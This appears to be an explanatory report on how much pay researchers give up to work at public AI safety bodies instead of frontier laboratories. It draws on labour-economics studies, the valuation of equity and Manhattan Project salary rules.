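# Mission-driven recruitment into public-interest and safety-focused AI work

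## What does it mean to accept lower pay for a mission?

Mission-driven recruitment means attracting staff with the purpose of the work when an employer cannot match what they would earn elsewhere. A mission here is a purpose beyond profit or personal gain that a worker values in the job itself. Charities, armies and public hospitals have long hired this way. In a standard economic account, *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak treat public bureaucracies and private nonprofits as organisations that pursue a mission instead of profit, often staffed by "motivated agents" who subscribe to that mission.

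People who accept lower pay for a mission can give up unusually large sums in artificial intelligence. Frontier laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models, compete for many of the same researchers as the governments and nonprofits that test those models and study their dangers. Those governments and nonprofits usually pay far less, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models for the British government. Governments have hired scarce scientists on modest pay before, for the atomic bomb and the Apollo Moon landings, and OpenAI itself began as a nonprofit. Learning from any of these cases requires knowing what the recruits gave up, which a comparison of salaries rarely shows.

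### Total compensation and equity

Total compensation is salary, bonus and the yearly value of equity. Equity means shares, options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) or similar claims on a company's value that it gives to staff. At a frontier laboratory, equity can be the larger part. OpenAI's UK subsidiary, which had an average of 110 employees in 2025, reported £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share-based compensation in its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). That averages about £794,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per employee.

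For one of these people, a hypothetical £150,000 offer from a public body would be a cut of 81% from the average salary alone and about 94% from salary and shares together. The recruit would keep 19 pence in the pound by the first measure and 6 by the second, a roughly threefold difference that is easy to miss when comparing the percentages. Even the fuller figure is rough, since the average includes commercial staff as well as researchers, and a few very large awards could pull it well above what a typical employee gets.

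The accounts also give a single value for share grants, which employees themselves struggle to value. A grant normally vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over four or five years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares. New share issues dilute the holding. If the company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up usually bars insiders from selling for a period, often 180 days. Tax may fall due before the employee can sell any shares to pay it.

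Stock is worth less than its market price to an owner who cannot sell it, sometimes much less. *Paper millionaires* (Kahl, Liu and Longstaff, 2002) models a person who holds shares in one firm, cannot sell them for a fixed time, and can invest any other wealth freely in bonds and a stock index. When the restriction lasted five years and the shares made up half the person's wealth, the person would have been better off selling at once for somewhere between 30% and 80% of market value. The loss arises because the holder carries the risk of a single company and has to spend cautiously until the restriction ends, and it is greatest for people who dislike risk.

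The market price may itself be too high. Newspapers usually value a private company by multiplying the price per share that its latest investors paid by its total number of shares. But those investors buy preferred shares, which carry protections that employees' common shares lack. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) uses the payments company Square as an example. In October 2014 Square sold preferred shares at $15.46, which implied a value of $6 billion across 388 million shares. But the contract promised the new investors at least $18.56 a share if Square went public. After accounting for such terms, Gornall and Strebulaev valued the company at $2.2 billion. Square listed a year later at $9 a share. An employee with an option to buy a common share at $9.11 might have valued the option at about $6.34, the difference between that price and what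 the investors paid, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimated its value at $2.85. Across 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, they found that the investors' price overstated the value of common shares by 58% on average, or 56% in a later version of the paper (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2019).

Employees can rarely do this arithmetic. *Taking Stock of Startup Stock Options* (2023), an American law review note, argues that employees lack the information to value their options accurately and that founders can misrepresent what the options are worth.

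None of these discounts transfers directly to the leading AI companies. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI has run at least eight share sales in five years, which paid employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic ran its first in May 2025. An employee who can sell some shares most years is much less restricted than the model assumes, although the company decides when a sale happens, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Even with a 50% discount on the shares in the British accounts, the hypothetical £150,000 job still pays about 90% less.

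### The pay gap and the decision to accept

A person's outside option is the best job they could take instead. The pay gap is the difference between the two jobs' total compensation as a share of the outside option's:

pay gap = (outside pay − mission pay) ÷ outside pay

Someone who could earn £400,000 but takes a mission job at £100,000 gives up 75% of their potential pay. The comparison is with what that person could earn, not with what the laboratory pays its average employee or its highest-paid staff.

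Each person also has a maximum acceptable sacrifice, the pay gap at which they would be indifferent between the mission job and the better-paid one. They take the mission job if the actual gap is smaller than this and decline it if the gap is larger.

A worker who accepts lower pay for a mission can be understood as buying the mission with the wages they give up. This idea adapts an old model from labour economics. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) describes a version by the economist Sherwin Rosen in which workers choose between a clean job and a dirty one. Each worker takes the dirty job only if the extra pay is at least the amount they personally require to put up with the dirt. In Rosen's terms, a worker sells labour and buys the attributes of the job in the same transaction. The mission job corresponds to the clean job in this model.

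A compensating differential is the part of a pay difference that offsets how pleasant, unpleasant or meaningful a job is. Pay can also differ for other reasons. Williams describes a classic study by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets of why American physicians earned about 32% more than dentists. They considered longer training, less certain income and prestige, and concluded that the main cause was the difficulty of getting into medicine, which the American Medical Association had deliberately increased. Dentists' lower income therefore did not measure how much they liked dentistry. Likewise, a government researcher may earn less than a laboratory researcher because the laboratory has no vacancy for them, or because immigration rules tie them to one employer. In these cases the researcher is not sacrificing pay, because they could not have taken the better-paid job.

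The rule also depends on which two jobs a person is comparing. Besley and Ghatak stress the match between an organisation's mission and the preferences of the people it hires, and a match with one mission does not carry over to another. A researcher might give up half their pay to test models for dangerous abilities but none of it to digitise tax records. Frontier laboratories also offer missions of their own. A researcher who believes that the best place to make AI safe is inside the company that builds it can find both higher pay and a purpose there, and may accept almost no pay cut for a public job.

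### How many people would accept

An employer's ability to recruit at lower pay depends on how many qualified people would accept the gap between its pay and what they could earn elsewhere. People differ in how much they would give up. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would prefer to work for. The average sacrifice people would accept is therefore a poor guide to how many posts an employer can fill. The whole distribution matters, and an employer that pays badly depends mainly on the people willing to give up the most.

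Suppose 2,000 people are qualified for a certain kind of AI safety research, each of whom could earn £1 million a year elsewhere. Of these, 60% would give up at least a tenth of that pay to do the research, 30% at least a quarter, 8% at least half and 1% at least nine-tenths. These groups overlap, since anyone who would give up nine-tenths would also give up half.

| Pay gap (invented) | Share who would accept | People available | Salary offered | Yearly pay bill if all are hired |
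|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 1,200 | £900,000 | £1,080 million |
| 25% | 30% | 600 | £750,000 | £450 million |
| 50% | 8% | 160 | £500,000 | £80 million |
| 90% | 1% | 20 | £100,000 | £2 million |

A team of 15 can fill every post at a tenth of the market rate, and its director could truthfully report that excellent people turn down much higher pay to work there. An organization that needs 150 such researchers cannot do the same, because only 20 people in the whole field would accept that salary. It has to offer about half the market rate, and one that needs 500 has to offer about three-quarters. These headcounts are upper limits, since they assume that every willing person hears of the job, applies, passes the security checks and is free to start.

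Hiring more researchers costs more than the newcomers' salaries, because the employer also has to raise the pay of those it already has. Going from 20 researchers to 160 adds £78 million to the pay bill, or about £557,000 for each of the 140 newcomers, though each of them earns only £500,000. The rest goes in raises to the original 20, who would have stayed for £100,000. Economists use the term "rent" for pay above the minimum a person would accept. Between 600 and 1,200 researchers, each extra recruit costs £1.05 million, more than that recruit could earn elsewhere. An employer could avoid this by paying each person their own minimum, but nobody has much reason to reveal what theirs is.

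Guesses about how many people would accept a pay cut are least reliable for the largest cuts. Williams works through a case in which workers' tastes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Fitted to the first two rows of the table, 60% at a gap of a tenth and 30% at a quarter, such a curve predicts about 69 people at a gap of half, where the invented schedule has 160. At nine-tenths it predicts a tenth of one person. Two fields could therefore have the same results in every survey of moderate pay cuts, even if only one of them could staff a team at very low pay. Likewise, a team that thrives at a gap of 90% is almost no evidence of how many people would come at 25%.

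### Four errors in reading real cases

Most accounts of people who took less money for a cause compare their pay with other people's, which is misleading when the two groups differ in ability. Suppose a public researcher earns £150,000 and laboratory researchers average £1 million, but the laboratory would have offered this researcher £300,000. The researcher earns 50% less than the laboratory would have paid them, but comparing their pay with the laboratory average gives a gap of 85%. More generally, Barigozzi and Burani state that lower wages in mission-driven work can mean either that motivated people accept less or that less productive people choose that work.

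The bias can also run the other way, because more able people can afford to give up some pay for a better job. If a public body attracts researchers whom a laboratory would have paid £3 million, comparing their pay with the £1 million average hides most of what they gave up. Hwang et al. concluded that labour market studies probably "severely underestimate" what people will pay for job attributes, because economists cannot observe workers' full productivity. Economists have struggled with this problem in statistical studies for decades, and *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) describes persistent problems of credibility. For a single recruit, it is simpler to compare the new salary with a competing written offer or the pay of the job they left.

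Even a correctly measured pay cut may not be a sacrifice for the mission. People also take lower pay for interesting problems, prestige, freedom to publish, shorter hours or a post that will raise their later earnings. Lamadon and colleagues attribute half of the variation in what the same worker would earn at different employers to aspects of jobs other than pay, and most employers have nothing resembling a mission. A useful test is to imagine the same job, with the same colleagues and problems, serving a purpose the person does not care about. Any pay cut they would still accept is for the work and its status. The distinction matters for retention because a well-funded company can also offer hard problems and famous colleagues. A public body that mistakes interest in the work for devotion to its cause will lose staff when a company makes such an offer.

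The pay someone gives up by declining equity should be judged by what they could have known at the time, not by what the shares were later worth. A software engineer who joined the rocket company SpaceX in 2022 received a salary of about $155,000 and shares then worth $365,000, according to figures from the pay-data site Levels.fyi in 商傳媒's *AI新創造富神話 OpenAI工程師持股傳飆破5000萬美元* (2026). By June 2026 the shares might have been worth more than $4 million. If someone had turned down that offer for a hypothetical mission job at $150,000, they would have earned 39% less than SpaceX's roughly $246,000 a year, counting the shares at their 2022 value and spreading them over four years. At the 2026 value, the SpaceX offer comes to about $1.16 million a year, and the gap grows to 87%. Only the 39% gap describes the decision, since nobody in 2022 could know the later value, though a candidate who already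 expected a steep rise would have put the gap somewhere between the two.

By Wilson's account, Anthropic's valuation rose from $58 billion at the time of its first share sale in May 2025 to $900 billion about a year later. A person who declined an offer early in that period missed out on a fortune without knowing it. Employees who resign now knowingly give up unvested shares at their current value, so today's price is the right one to use for them. Two people who move to the same public job in the same month, one from a university and one from an AI laboratory, can therefore make very different financial sacrifices.

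Sources that cover only people who took a lower-paid job show that such people exist, but not how many there are. In Rosen's model, workers in clean jobs value cleanliness more than the average worker does because those who value it less have taken other jobs. In the invented example, all 20 researchers on the lowest-paid team would say they were willing to give up nine-tenths of their pay, but only 1% of researchers in the field are. Profiles of people who left a rich company for a public institute have the same defect, as do staff surveys and veterans' recollections. They leave out how many people the employer approached, how many declined, and how many saw the salary and never applied.

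### Why the same cut may cost a wealthy person less

The percentage of pay someone gives up is an imperfect measure of hardship, because people can have other income. For example, two researchers who could each earn £1 million at a laboratory might each be offered £100,000 elsewhere, a 90% pay cut. If one has no savings, their annual spending money also falls by 90%. If the other draws £600,000 a year from investments, their spending money falls from £1.6 million to £700,000, or by 56%. The second researcher could be more likely to accept without caring more about the mission.

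Suppose two researchers could each earn £1 million a year elsewhere, and one also receives £600,000 a year from investments. If each would give up at most half of their total spending money, the researcher without investments would accept a salary of £500,000 or more, so the maximum acceptable sacrifice is 50% of outside pay. The other would give up as much as £800,000 and accept a salary of £200,000, which is a sacrifice of 80%. With £1 million a year from investments, this person would work for nothing. In general, the maximum acceptable sacrifice grows by the ratio of other income to outside pay, which here raises it by 60%, from 50% to 80%. Real people may not hold to a fixed share, and some take on expensive commitments as they grow richer, but the maximum acceptable sacrifice should still rise with other income as long as an extra pound matters less to richer people.

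Rising equity at frontier laboratories makes their staff harder to hire away because it widens the pay gap for everyone who could work there, but share sales make some long-serving employees easier to hire because they no longer need a salary. Wealth on paper does not have the same effect. Kahl and colleagues found that people with stock they could not sell chose to spend much less than they would have if they could sell it, even when they could borrow against it. The person most likely to accept a very large pay cut has already sold shares and has few unvested ones left to lose.

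## What do studies show about pay, mission and who applies?

Economists infer the most pay a person would give up for work they prefer from competing job offers, experiments with job advertisements and national wage records. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people outside AI, and most of it concerns pay gaps of a quarter or less. The closest match to AI research comes from biology, but the biologists gave up pay to keep publishing rather than to serve the public.

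### What biologists gave up to do science

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, asked whether firms that let their researchers work and publish like academics can pay them less. Comparing salaries between firms that allow publication and firms that forbid it does not answer the question, because able scientists get better offers from both kinds of firm. Stern therefore surveyed biologists finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and collected all the final-round offers each had. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), lecture notes that work through the paper's tables.

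Comparing the salaries that scientists accept can hide how much pay they give up to publish, because abler scientists get higher offers. Suppose an ordinary biologist is offered $100,000 by a firm that forbids publishing and $80,000 by one that allows it, while an outstanding biologist is offered $150,000 and $120,000 by two similar firms. Each would earn 20% less by choosing to publish. But if the ordinary biologist takes the job that forbids publishing and the outstanding one takes the job that allows it, a survey of accepted salaries will show $100,000 for the first and $120,000 for the second, and freedom to publish will appear to raise pay by 20%. Stern avoided this problem by comparing only offers made to the same person, since employers' views of that person's ability affected all the offers alike.

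When Stern pooled everyone's offers, science-friendly jobs seemed to pay slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance. When Stern compared the offers each person received, the science-friendly jobs paid less, by about 20% according to Williams. A discount also appeared when Stern left out academic posts.

It is less clear what the 20% measures. In Stern's model, a firm that does open science may also get more out of a good researcher, who can use rival offers to bargain for part of the gain. The difference in pay between a science-friendly job and an ordinary one is then

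pay difference = ability × (researcher's share of the productivity gain − taste for science)

If the researcher's share is worth 10% of salary and the observed discount is 20%, the taste for science must be worth 30%, so the discount understates it. But career plans could make the discount overstate that taste. Publications are public evidence of a scientist's quality and can raise later salaries, so a biologist who takes less money in order to publish may be doing it to earn more later. Williams notes that the paper does not rule this out. The method also assumes that science-friendly firms do not differ from the others in other ways that affect pay, and the sample of 66 people is small.

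Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, define that taste as a desire for independence, publishing, recognition from peers and basic research. In their survey of more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering, those who preferred careers in industry had less of this taste and cared more about salary. These were stated preferences of people who had not yet taken a job. More importantly for AI safety, a taste for science is different from commitment to a social mission, since a chemist developing shampoo can have independence, publications and recognition from peers.

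*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* reports that the wage gap between academic and industrial scientists falls from 28% to 13% after adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics. It also reports that the wage an academic could expect in industry rose with the time they spent on development and fell with the time they spent on research. The same may hold in AI safety. A researcher who builds training systems could probably earn much more elsewhere than one who writes about the theory of deception, and so may give up far more by taking the same public salary.

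### The price of a social purpose

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested whether job applicants would accept lower pay after learning about an employer's good works. The first experiment used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Burbano posed as a company and asked 434 workers for the lowest pay, from 0 to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute image task. A random draw then set the actual pay, and only workers who had already agreed to accept that amount could do the task, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Workers who had read about the company's charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the others. This difference of about 12% was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval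 ratings, who normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers. The message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

The second experiment found the largest discount in this literature, but the estimate is fragile. A real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace where freelancers bid for work. Some of the 79 bidders first read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, and the rest bid $131, a difference of 44%. But 46% of the bidders who saw no message lived in the United States, compared with 26% of those who saw it, and a correspondingly larger share of the second group lived in Asia. Adjusting for location and experience reduced the difference from $58 to $49. With fewer adjustments, and without the highest and lowest 2% of bids, it was $33. The message also promised customers excellent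 service, and Burbano could not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of the message.

Neither experiment shows that workers accepted lower pay for the sake of a purpose. In the Mechanical Turk survey, workers who asked for the least tended to take the charitable giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well. Feeling good about the employer had no clear connection with lower pay demands once Burbano took workers' other beliefs into account. A freelancer who has never met a client has good reason to accept less from one who seems likely to pay. A researcher with a government job offer has little doubt that the salary will arrive, so this part of the discount should mostly disappear.

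Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tested something closer to ordinary employment. They set up a data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities, and sent 1,103 people who replied a job description offering either $11 or $15 an hour. About half of the descriptions included four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities, such as some improving education for poor children, and that the firm served these clients at cost.

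| Wage offered | Applied after the plain letter | Applied after the letter about charities |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The extra sentences raised applications by about 8 percentage points at either wage, and the extra $4 raised them by about 11 points with either letter. If applications rise evenly between the two wages, the $11 job with a social purpose attracted as many people as a job without one at about $14, so the purpose was worth about $3 an hour, a pay gap of about 22%. The paper's abstract gives a higher estimate, describing the message's effect as comparable to that of a 36% wage increase. That is the $4 increase, which had a visibly larger effect.

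These figures are also less precise than they look. Hedblom and colleagues report a margin of less than half a percentage point either side of the message's effect, but the standard errors they give for the four groups imply a much wider range for that effect, from roughly 3 to 14 points.

Among the 170 people the firm hired, those who had read about the charities took an estimated 15% less time per image and were slightly more accurate. Recruits who had received both the higher wage and the message outperformed those who had received neither by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Pay and purpose seem to have reinforced each other here, which may reassure employers who fear that money will weaken the appeal of a cause. However, nobody worked for the lower wage for long, since the job lasted ten days and the average recruit worked on about five of them, for two hours at a time.

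Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, looked for the same kind of discount in long-term earnings across Sweden, using private-sector employment records from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability and treated the top fifth as sustainable. The main analysis covers men, because Swedish military enlistment tests had measured their reasoning and personality in youth. With those scores, the researchers could compare workers of similar ability in the same detailed occupation.

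Workers in sustainable industries earned about 8% less than workers in other industries. The difference was 13% in occupations that exist almost everywhere. Among workers who moved between sustainable and other industries, it was about 5%, both when comparing different people and when comparing the same person before and after a move.

Industries with a clean reputation could pay less for reasons unrelated to workers' values. Oil and chemical companies, for example, may be profitable and share some of the profit with employees in every job. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared firms within the same industry and found that those with the best environmental ratings paid about 4% less than their peers. This is a more convincing estimate of how a good reputation alone affects pay, although it comes mainly from large listed companies. The researchers found no sign that workers in sustainable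 industries had shorter hours or later made up the difference through faster pay rises. They concede that "no individual test is decisive".

The Swedish records do not support the idea that wealth makes it easier to accept a pay cut. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, men in the richest fifth were 2.4 percentage points less likely than those in the poorest fifth to work in a sustainable industry, and this difference disappeared in comparisons of the same men over time. A pay gap of 5% or 8% is probably too small for savings to matter much. People can take a cut of that size without a private fortune, but they may need one if the cut is ten times larger.

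### A model of motivated workers

All these estimates treat the mission as a benefit that the worker buys with lost wages. In Besley and Ghatak's model it also changes how hard people work, and so what an employer should pay them. A worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays a bonus *b* when it happens. A worker who shares the organisation's mission gets a further satisfaction θ from success, and one who does not gets nothing further. The worker's expected payoff is

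*e* × (*b* + θ) − *e*²/2

plus any fixed wage. The best choice of effort is *e* = *b* + θ, so a pound's worth of satisfaction motivates exactly as much as a pound of bonus. The employer cannot see effort, only success or failure, and cannot fine a worker who fails. If the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the employer does best by setting

*b* = (π − θ)/2

as long as success is worth more to the employer than to the worker. The more the worker cares, the smaller the bonus.

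In an example with money measured in units of £100,000, success is worth £80,000 to the employer. If the worker is indifferent to the project's success, the employer does best by offering a £40,000 bonus for it. The project then succeeds 40% of the time, and the worker's average pay is £16,000. If the worker instead gets satisfaction worth £40,000 from success, the best bonus falls to £20,000, the chance of success rises to 60% and average pay falls to £12,000. After paying the bonus, the employer keeps £36,000 on average, compared with £16,000 with the indifferent worker.

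Besley and Ghatak concluded that organisations gain a great deal from matching people to missions they believe in, and can then rely less on financial incentives. But strong competition for workers eliminates the discount. In the example, the motivated worker's job is worth £18,000 after subtracting the cost of effort. If another employer offers a job worth £32,000 on the same basis, the mission organisation has to double its bonus to £40,000 to keep the worker. It still gains £32,000 on average, but it now pays the same bonus as it would have paid an indifferent worker.

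When a mission-driven organisation raises pay for everybody, it attracts more applicants who care less about the mission. Strongly committed people would already have applied for less, so they become a smaller share of the applicants, but their number doesn't fall. Suppose 100 people apply at the old salary, 40 of them deeply committed. If a raise brings in 36 more applicants, none of them committed, the committed share falls from 40% to 29%. An employer that can tell the two groups apart loses only the cost of interviewing the extra applicants. Higher pay drives committed people away only if it changes what they think of the job.

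### Does higher pay drive away the committed?

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied how BRAC, a large development charity, recruited village health promoters in Uganda. Women in different places heard different figures for a promoter's expected earnings. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports a total sample of 11,708 women. Of these, 6,845 took part in an experiment on how the advertised earnings affected their view of the job, and 4,863 were potential applicants in the recruitment experiment.

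Advertising higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill the post. But women who heard the higher figures thought the job did less good for the community, and those with the strongest wish to help others were less inclined to apply. *Financial Incentives as Signals* estimates this crowding-out of prosocial candidates at 13 percentage points. The experiment on perceptions gives a reason to think that some of these women stayed away, and that their share didn't fall only because the pool grew, as in the invented example. The loss mattered because, as Deserranno found, the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

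In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) got a different result when the Mexican government was hiring for public posts. Higher salaries drew applicants who had higher IQ scores and were no less inclined towards public-sector work. The government randomly varied the salary announced at each recruitment site, then chose at random which suitable candidates to offer jobs. Applicants took exams designed to measure intellectual ability, personality and motivation. J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* gives the sample as 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities.

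Higher pay also made candidates more likely to accept an offer. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated an elasticity of labour supply of around 2, which means that 1% more pay brings in about 2% more workers. With an elasticity of exactly 2, each extra recruit raises the pay bill by one and a half times their own salary, because existing staff get the raise too. Candidates were much less likely to accept posts that were far away or in less attractive municipalities, though higher wages partly offset this. The main weakness for this report is the measure of motivation, because exams can record what applicants say about public service before they start work, when they have an obvious interest in sounding keen.

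The third experiment varied the emphasis on career prospects instead of pay. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf et al. (2020) worked with the Zambian government on a national campaign to recruit community health workers for a new position. Some recruitment materials stressed the chance of promotion and others stressed service to the community. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an earlier version of the study, raises the same concern as Deserranno, that strong incentives might put off people with prosocial motives by signalling what kind of job it is.

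The applicants who responded to career prospects were less prosocial on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented, whom the government would not have hired anyway. The extra applicants near the top were more talented and just as prosocial, and they did better work once hired. Child malnutrition fell by 25% in the areas they served, compared with areas whose health workers had responded to the community message. This is the only one of the three studies that measures how recruitment affected the people the service was meant to help. It is weak evidence about salaries, though, since a promise of promotion may appeal to ambitious altruists in a way that higher pay does not.

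The three teams measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Deserranno found that higher pay put off committed applicants in Uganda, where people also used the pay to judge what the job was like. A villager who knows little about a health promoter's work may reasonably guess that a well-paid one sells more and helps less. Someone applying for a government post in Mexico probably has firmer ideas about what the post involves, and so learns less about it from a higher salary. In Zambia the average applicant became less prosocial, roughly as in Uganda, but the government selected from the top of the pool and so did not hire the people who had lowered the average. Nobody has run a single experiment that varies both how familiar the job is and how strictly the employer selects, so this explanation fits the findings but has not been tested.

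Raising pay seems unlikely to make a public AI institute look like a place people work for the money. If it pays 10% of what a frontier laboratory would and doubles its salaries, applicants can still see that the job pays only a fifth of the alternative. The risk might be greater for a nonprofit that matched the laboratories' pay. For both, the experience in Zambia suggests spending some effort on selection, since an employer that can recognise commitment has less reason to test for it by keeping pay low.

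### What AI researchers say

Direct evidence on AI researchers is thin, and the best-known survey predates the current market. In 2020 Aiken, Kagan and Page of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 American AI professionals about work funded by the Department of Defense. Most respondents were positive or neutral about such work, although there had been loud protests at technology companies over military contracts and many people in Washington assumed the industry would refuse to help. Respondents were more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose.

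This fits Besley and Ghatak's emphasis on the match between a person and a particular mission. But the survey was small, and a respondent could approve of a Pentagon project without considering a job there. Accepting a government salary in 2026 can mean giving up most of one's income. The survey also took place two years before ChatGPT was released, before share awards came to make up much of the pay at the leading laboratories.

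Stern's method would suit this question because a researcher with offers from both a frontier laboratory and a public institute knows both salaries, the value of the shares and which job they chose. A survey of sixty or seventy such people would be enough for a first estimate, provided it also reached those who chose the laboratory. It would still miss researchers who saw the public salary and never applied.

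### From a gap of a fifth to a gap of four-fifths

The discounts in these studies come from jobs in which very different amounts of money were at stake.

| Study | What the lower-paid job offered | Discount | What workers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | Freedom to do and publish science | About 20% | Part of a salary in a long-term post |
| Burbano, Mechanical Turk | An employer that gives to charity | 12% | 2 cents |
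| Burbano, Elance | An employer with social aims | 44% before adjustments | $58 on one job |
| Hedblom and colleagues | Cheap services for charities | About 22%, inferred from applications | $3 an hour for up to ten days |
| Krueger and colleagues | A clean environmental reputation | 4% to 13% | Part of yearly earnings |

Only the studies by Stern and by Krueger and colleagues looked at jobs that people live on, and they found pay discounts of 4% to about 20%. A public institute that pays £150,000 to someone with a £1 million offer is asking for an 85% discount. It is hard to extend the results that far, both because AI salaries are much higher than those in the studies and because an average or market discount does not show what the most committed people would do.

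Suppose someone would give up £20,000 of a £100,000 salary for a mission, in line with the biologists, and their best offer elsewhere then rises to £1 million. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the mission is worth a fixed sum, so this person would still give up only £20,000, or 2%. In Stern's model, the value of doing science grows with ability, so if pay grows in step with ability, they would still give up 20%, or £200,000. In either case, the institute would have no chance of hiring them.

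Both models, however, treat an extra pound as equally valuable at any income, which is reasonable for small differences in pay but not for large ones. Suppose instead that an extra pound matters a quarter as much to a person whose income is twice as high. If the mission matters to them as much as before and they have no other income, someone who would accept as little as £80,000 over an outside offer of £100,000 would accept about £286,000 over £1 million, a pay cut of 71%. They would accept £320,000 over £1.6 million, a cut of 80%, and would never require more than £400,000, whatever the outside offer. The same choice at £100,000 is therefore consistent with a pay cut of 2%, 20% or 71% at £1 million, depending on how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as income rises. None of these studies measured that at the salaries AI researchers now receive.

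The other obstacle is that market discounts reflect what employers must offer to attract the workers they need who are hardest to persuade. Sweden's sustainable industries account for about 32% of the working years in the data. To fill that many jobs, employers have to attract many people who care only a little about the environment, and the discount can be no larger than those people will accept. The small Swedish discount therefore does not rule out that a small group would accept a much larger one.

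Extrapolating the size of that group is guesswork. Suppose that the elasticity of 2 from Mexico held at every level of pay, and that all 2,000 of the imaginary AI safety researchers in the earlier example would take a public job at full market pay. The number willing to take the job would then fall with the square of the salary, to 500 at half the market rate, 80 at a fifth and 20 at a tenth. The bell curve from the same example gives fewer than one person at a fifth. The experiments can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because no participant had to live on a fifth of their market pay.

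## Did Manhattan Project scientists take lower pay?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is mostly a poor example of people accepting low salaries. It does seem to offer cases that the experiments lack, of eminent scientists leaving good positions for government work they thought vital. But at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, established scientists were supposed to earn the same as before. They gave up comfort, freedom of movement and other research, at a time when the war had closed off most of their alternatives.

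The main evidence is *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, 1961), the laboratory's official history for 1943 to 1945. It covers the laboratory's pay rules and the quarrels over them. David Hawkins wrote it in 1946 after three years in the laboratory's administration, including a year in the personnel office, so he describes the quarrels from the laboratory's side.

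### Two ways of setting a salary

The University of California employed the civilian staff under a contract with the army, and scientists' pay followed one of two standards. Younger scientists generally started on a pay scale borrowed from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the federal agency that organised much of the country's wartime research. The scale was based on a scientist's degrees and the years since receiving them. The other standard was "no loss, no gain", which meant that a scientist's new pay should match their old pay.

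Academics needed a conversion, because universities normally based their salaries on a ten-month year and Los Alamos worked all twelve. The laboratory therefore paid them at twelve-tenths of their previous rate. For a professor on $4,000 a year, the sum is

- old monthly pay: $4,000 ÷ 10 = $400
- new yearly pay: $4,000 × 12/10 = $4,800
- new monthly pay: $4,800 ÷ 12 = $400

The professor's yearly salary rises by 20% because he works two more months at the same monthly rate. Whether he is better off depends on what he used to earn in those months. If he earned nothing, he now earns $800 more but has less free time. If he made $800 from summer teaching and lectures, he breaks even. If he made $1,200, his old income was $5,200, and he now earns about 8% less.

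A rule like this gives almost no evidence of how much pay scientists would have given up. A physicist who might have come for half his salary received the same offer as one who might have refused a 5% cut, and both could accept it. A public AI institute that copied the rule would have to pay £1 million a year to a researcher who earned that much in salary and shares at a frontier laboratory.

### Grievances over pay

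Because the laboratory matched people's previous pay, it also preserved existing inequalities. Scientists from industry arrived on higher salaries than those from universities. Technicians without degrees often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them, because their skills were scarce and the laboratory had to pay them the going rate. A university physicist could therefore resent a colleague's higher pay without having taken a pay cut.

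Raises caused even more trouble. The laboratory had promised increases for merit and length of service but had no procedure for awarding them. In June 1943 its new personnel director, the physicist D. L. Hughes, drew up a pay scale and a plan for raises. The plan did not provide for increasing salaries above $400 a month, which in effect froze them. The professor in the example would have started at exactly $400.

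Hughes submitted this modest plan in June and tried again in October and December, but the army did not approve it until 2 February 1944, when the laboratory had been operating for about a year. Until then the laboratory could not run any promotion system. The OSRD scale provided for a yearly increase, but the army's contracting officer, Lieutenant Colonel S. L. Stewart, would not allow this increase without an approved policy for the whole laboratory.

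A working agreement in July 1944 limited yearly raises to 15% of a job's minimum pay and barred raises for anyone earning more than $400 a month. In January 1945, Hughes's successor, C. D. Shane, pressed the army to lift the $400 limit. The army allowed some individual exceptions and later made such raises regular, but another dispute broke out in July, and Shane resigned at the end of the war.

Hawkins calls salary policy the personnel office's "greatest single difficulty". He blames much of this on distance, because Stewart could veto pay decisions at Los Alamos but worked in Los Angeles, where he was also busy with purchasing. The personnel office was also too weak to argue its case well.

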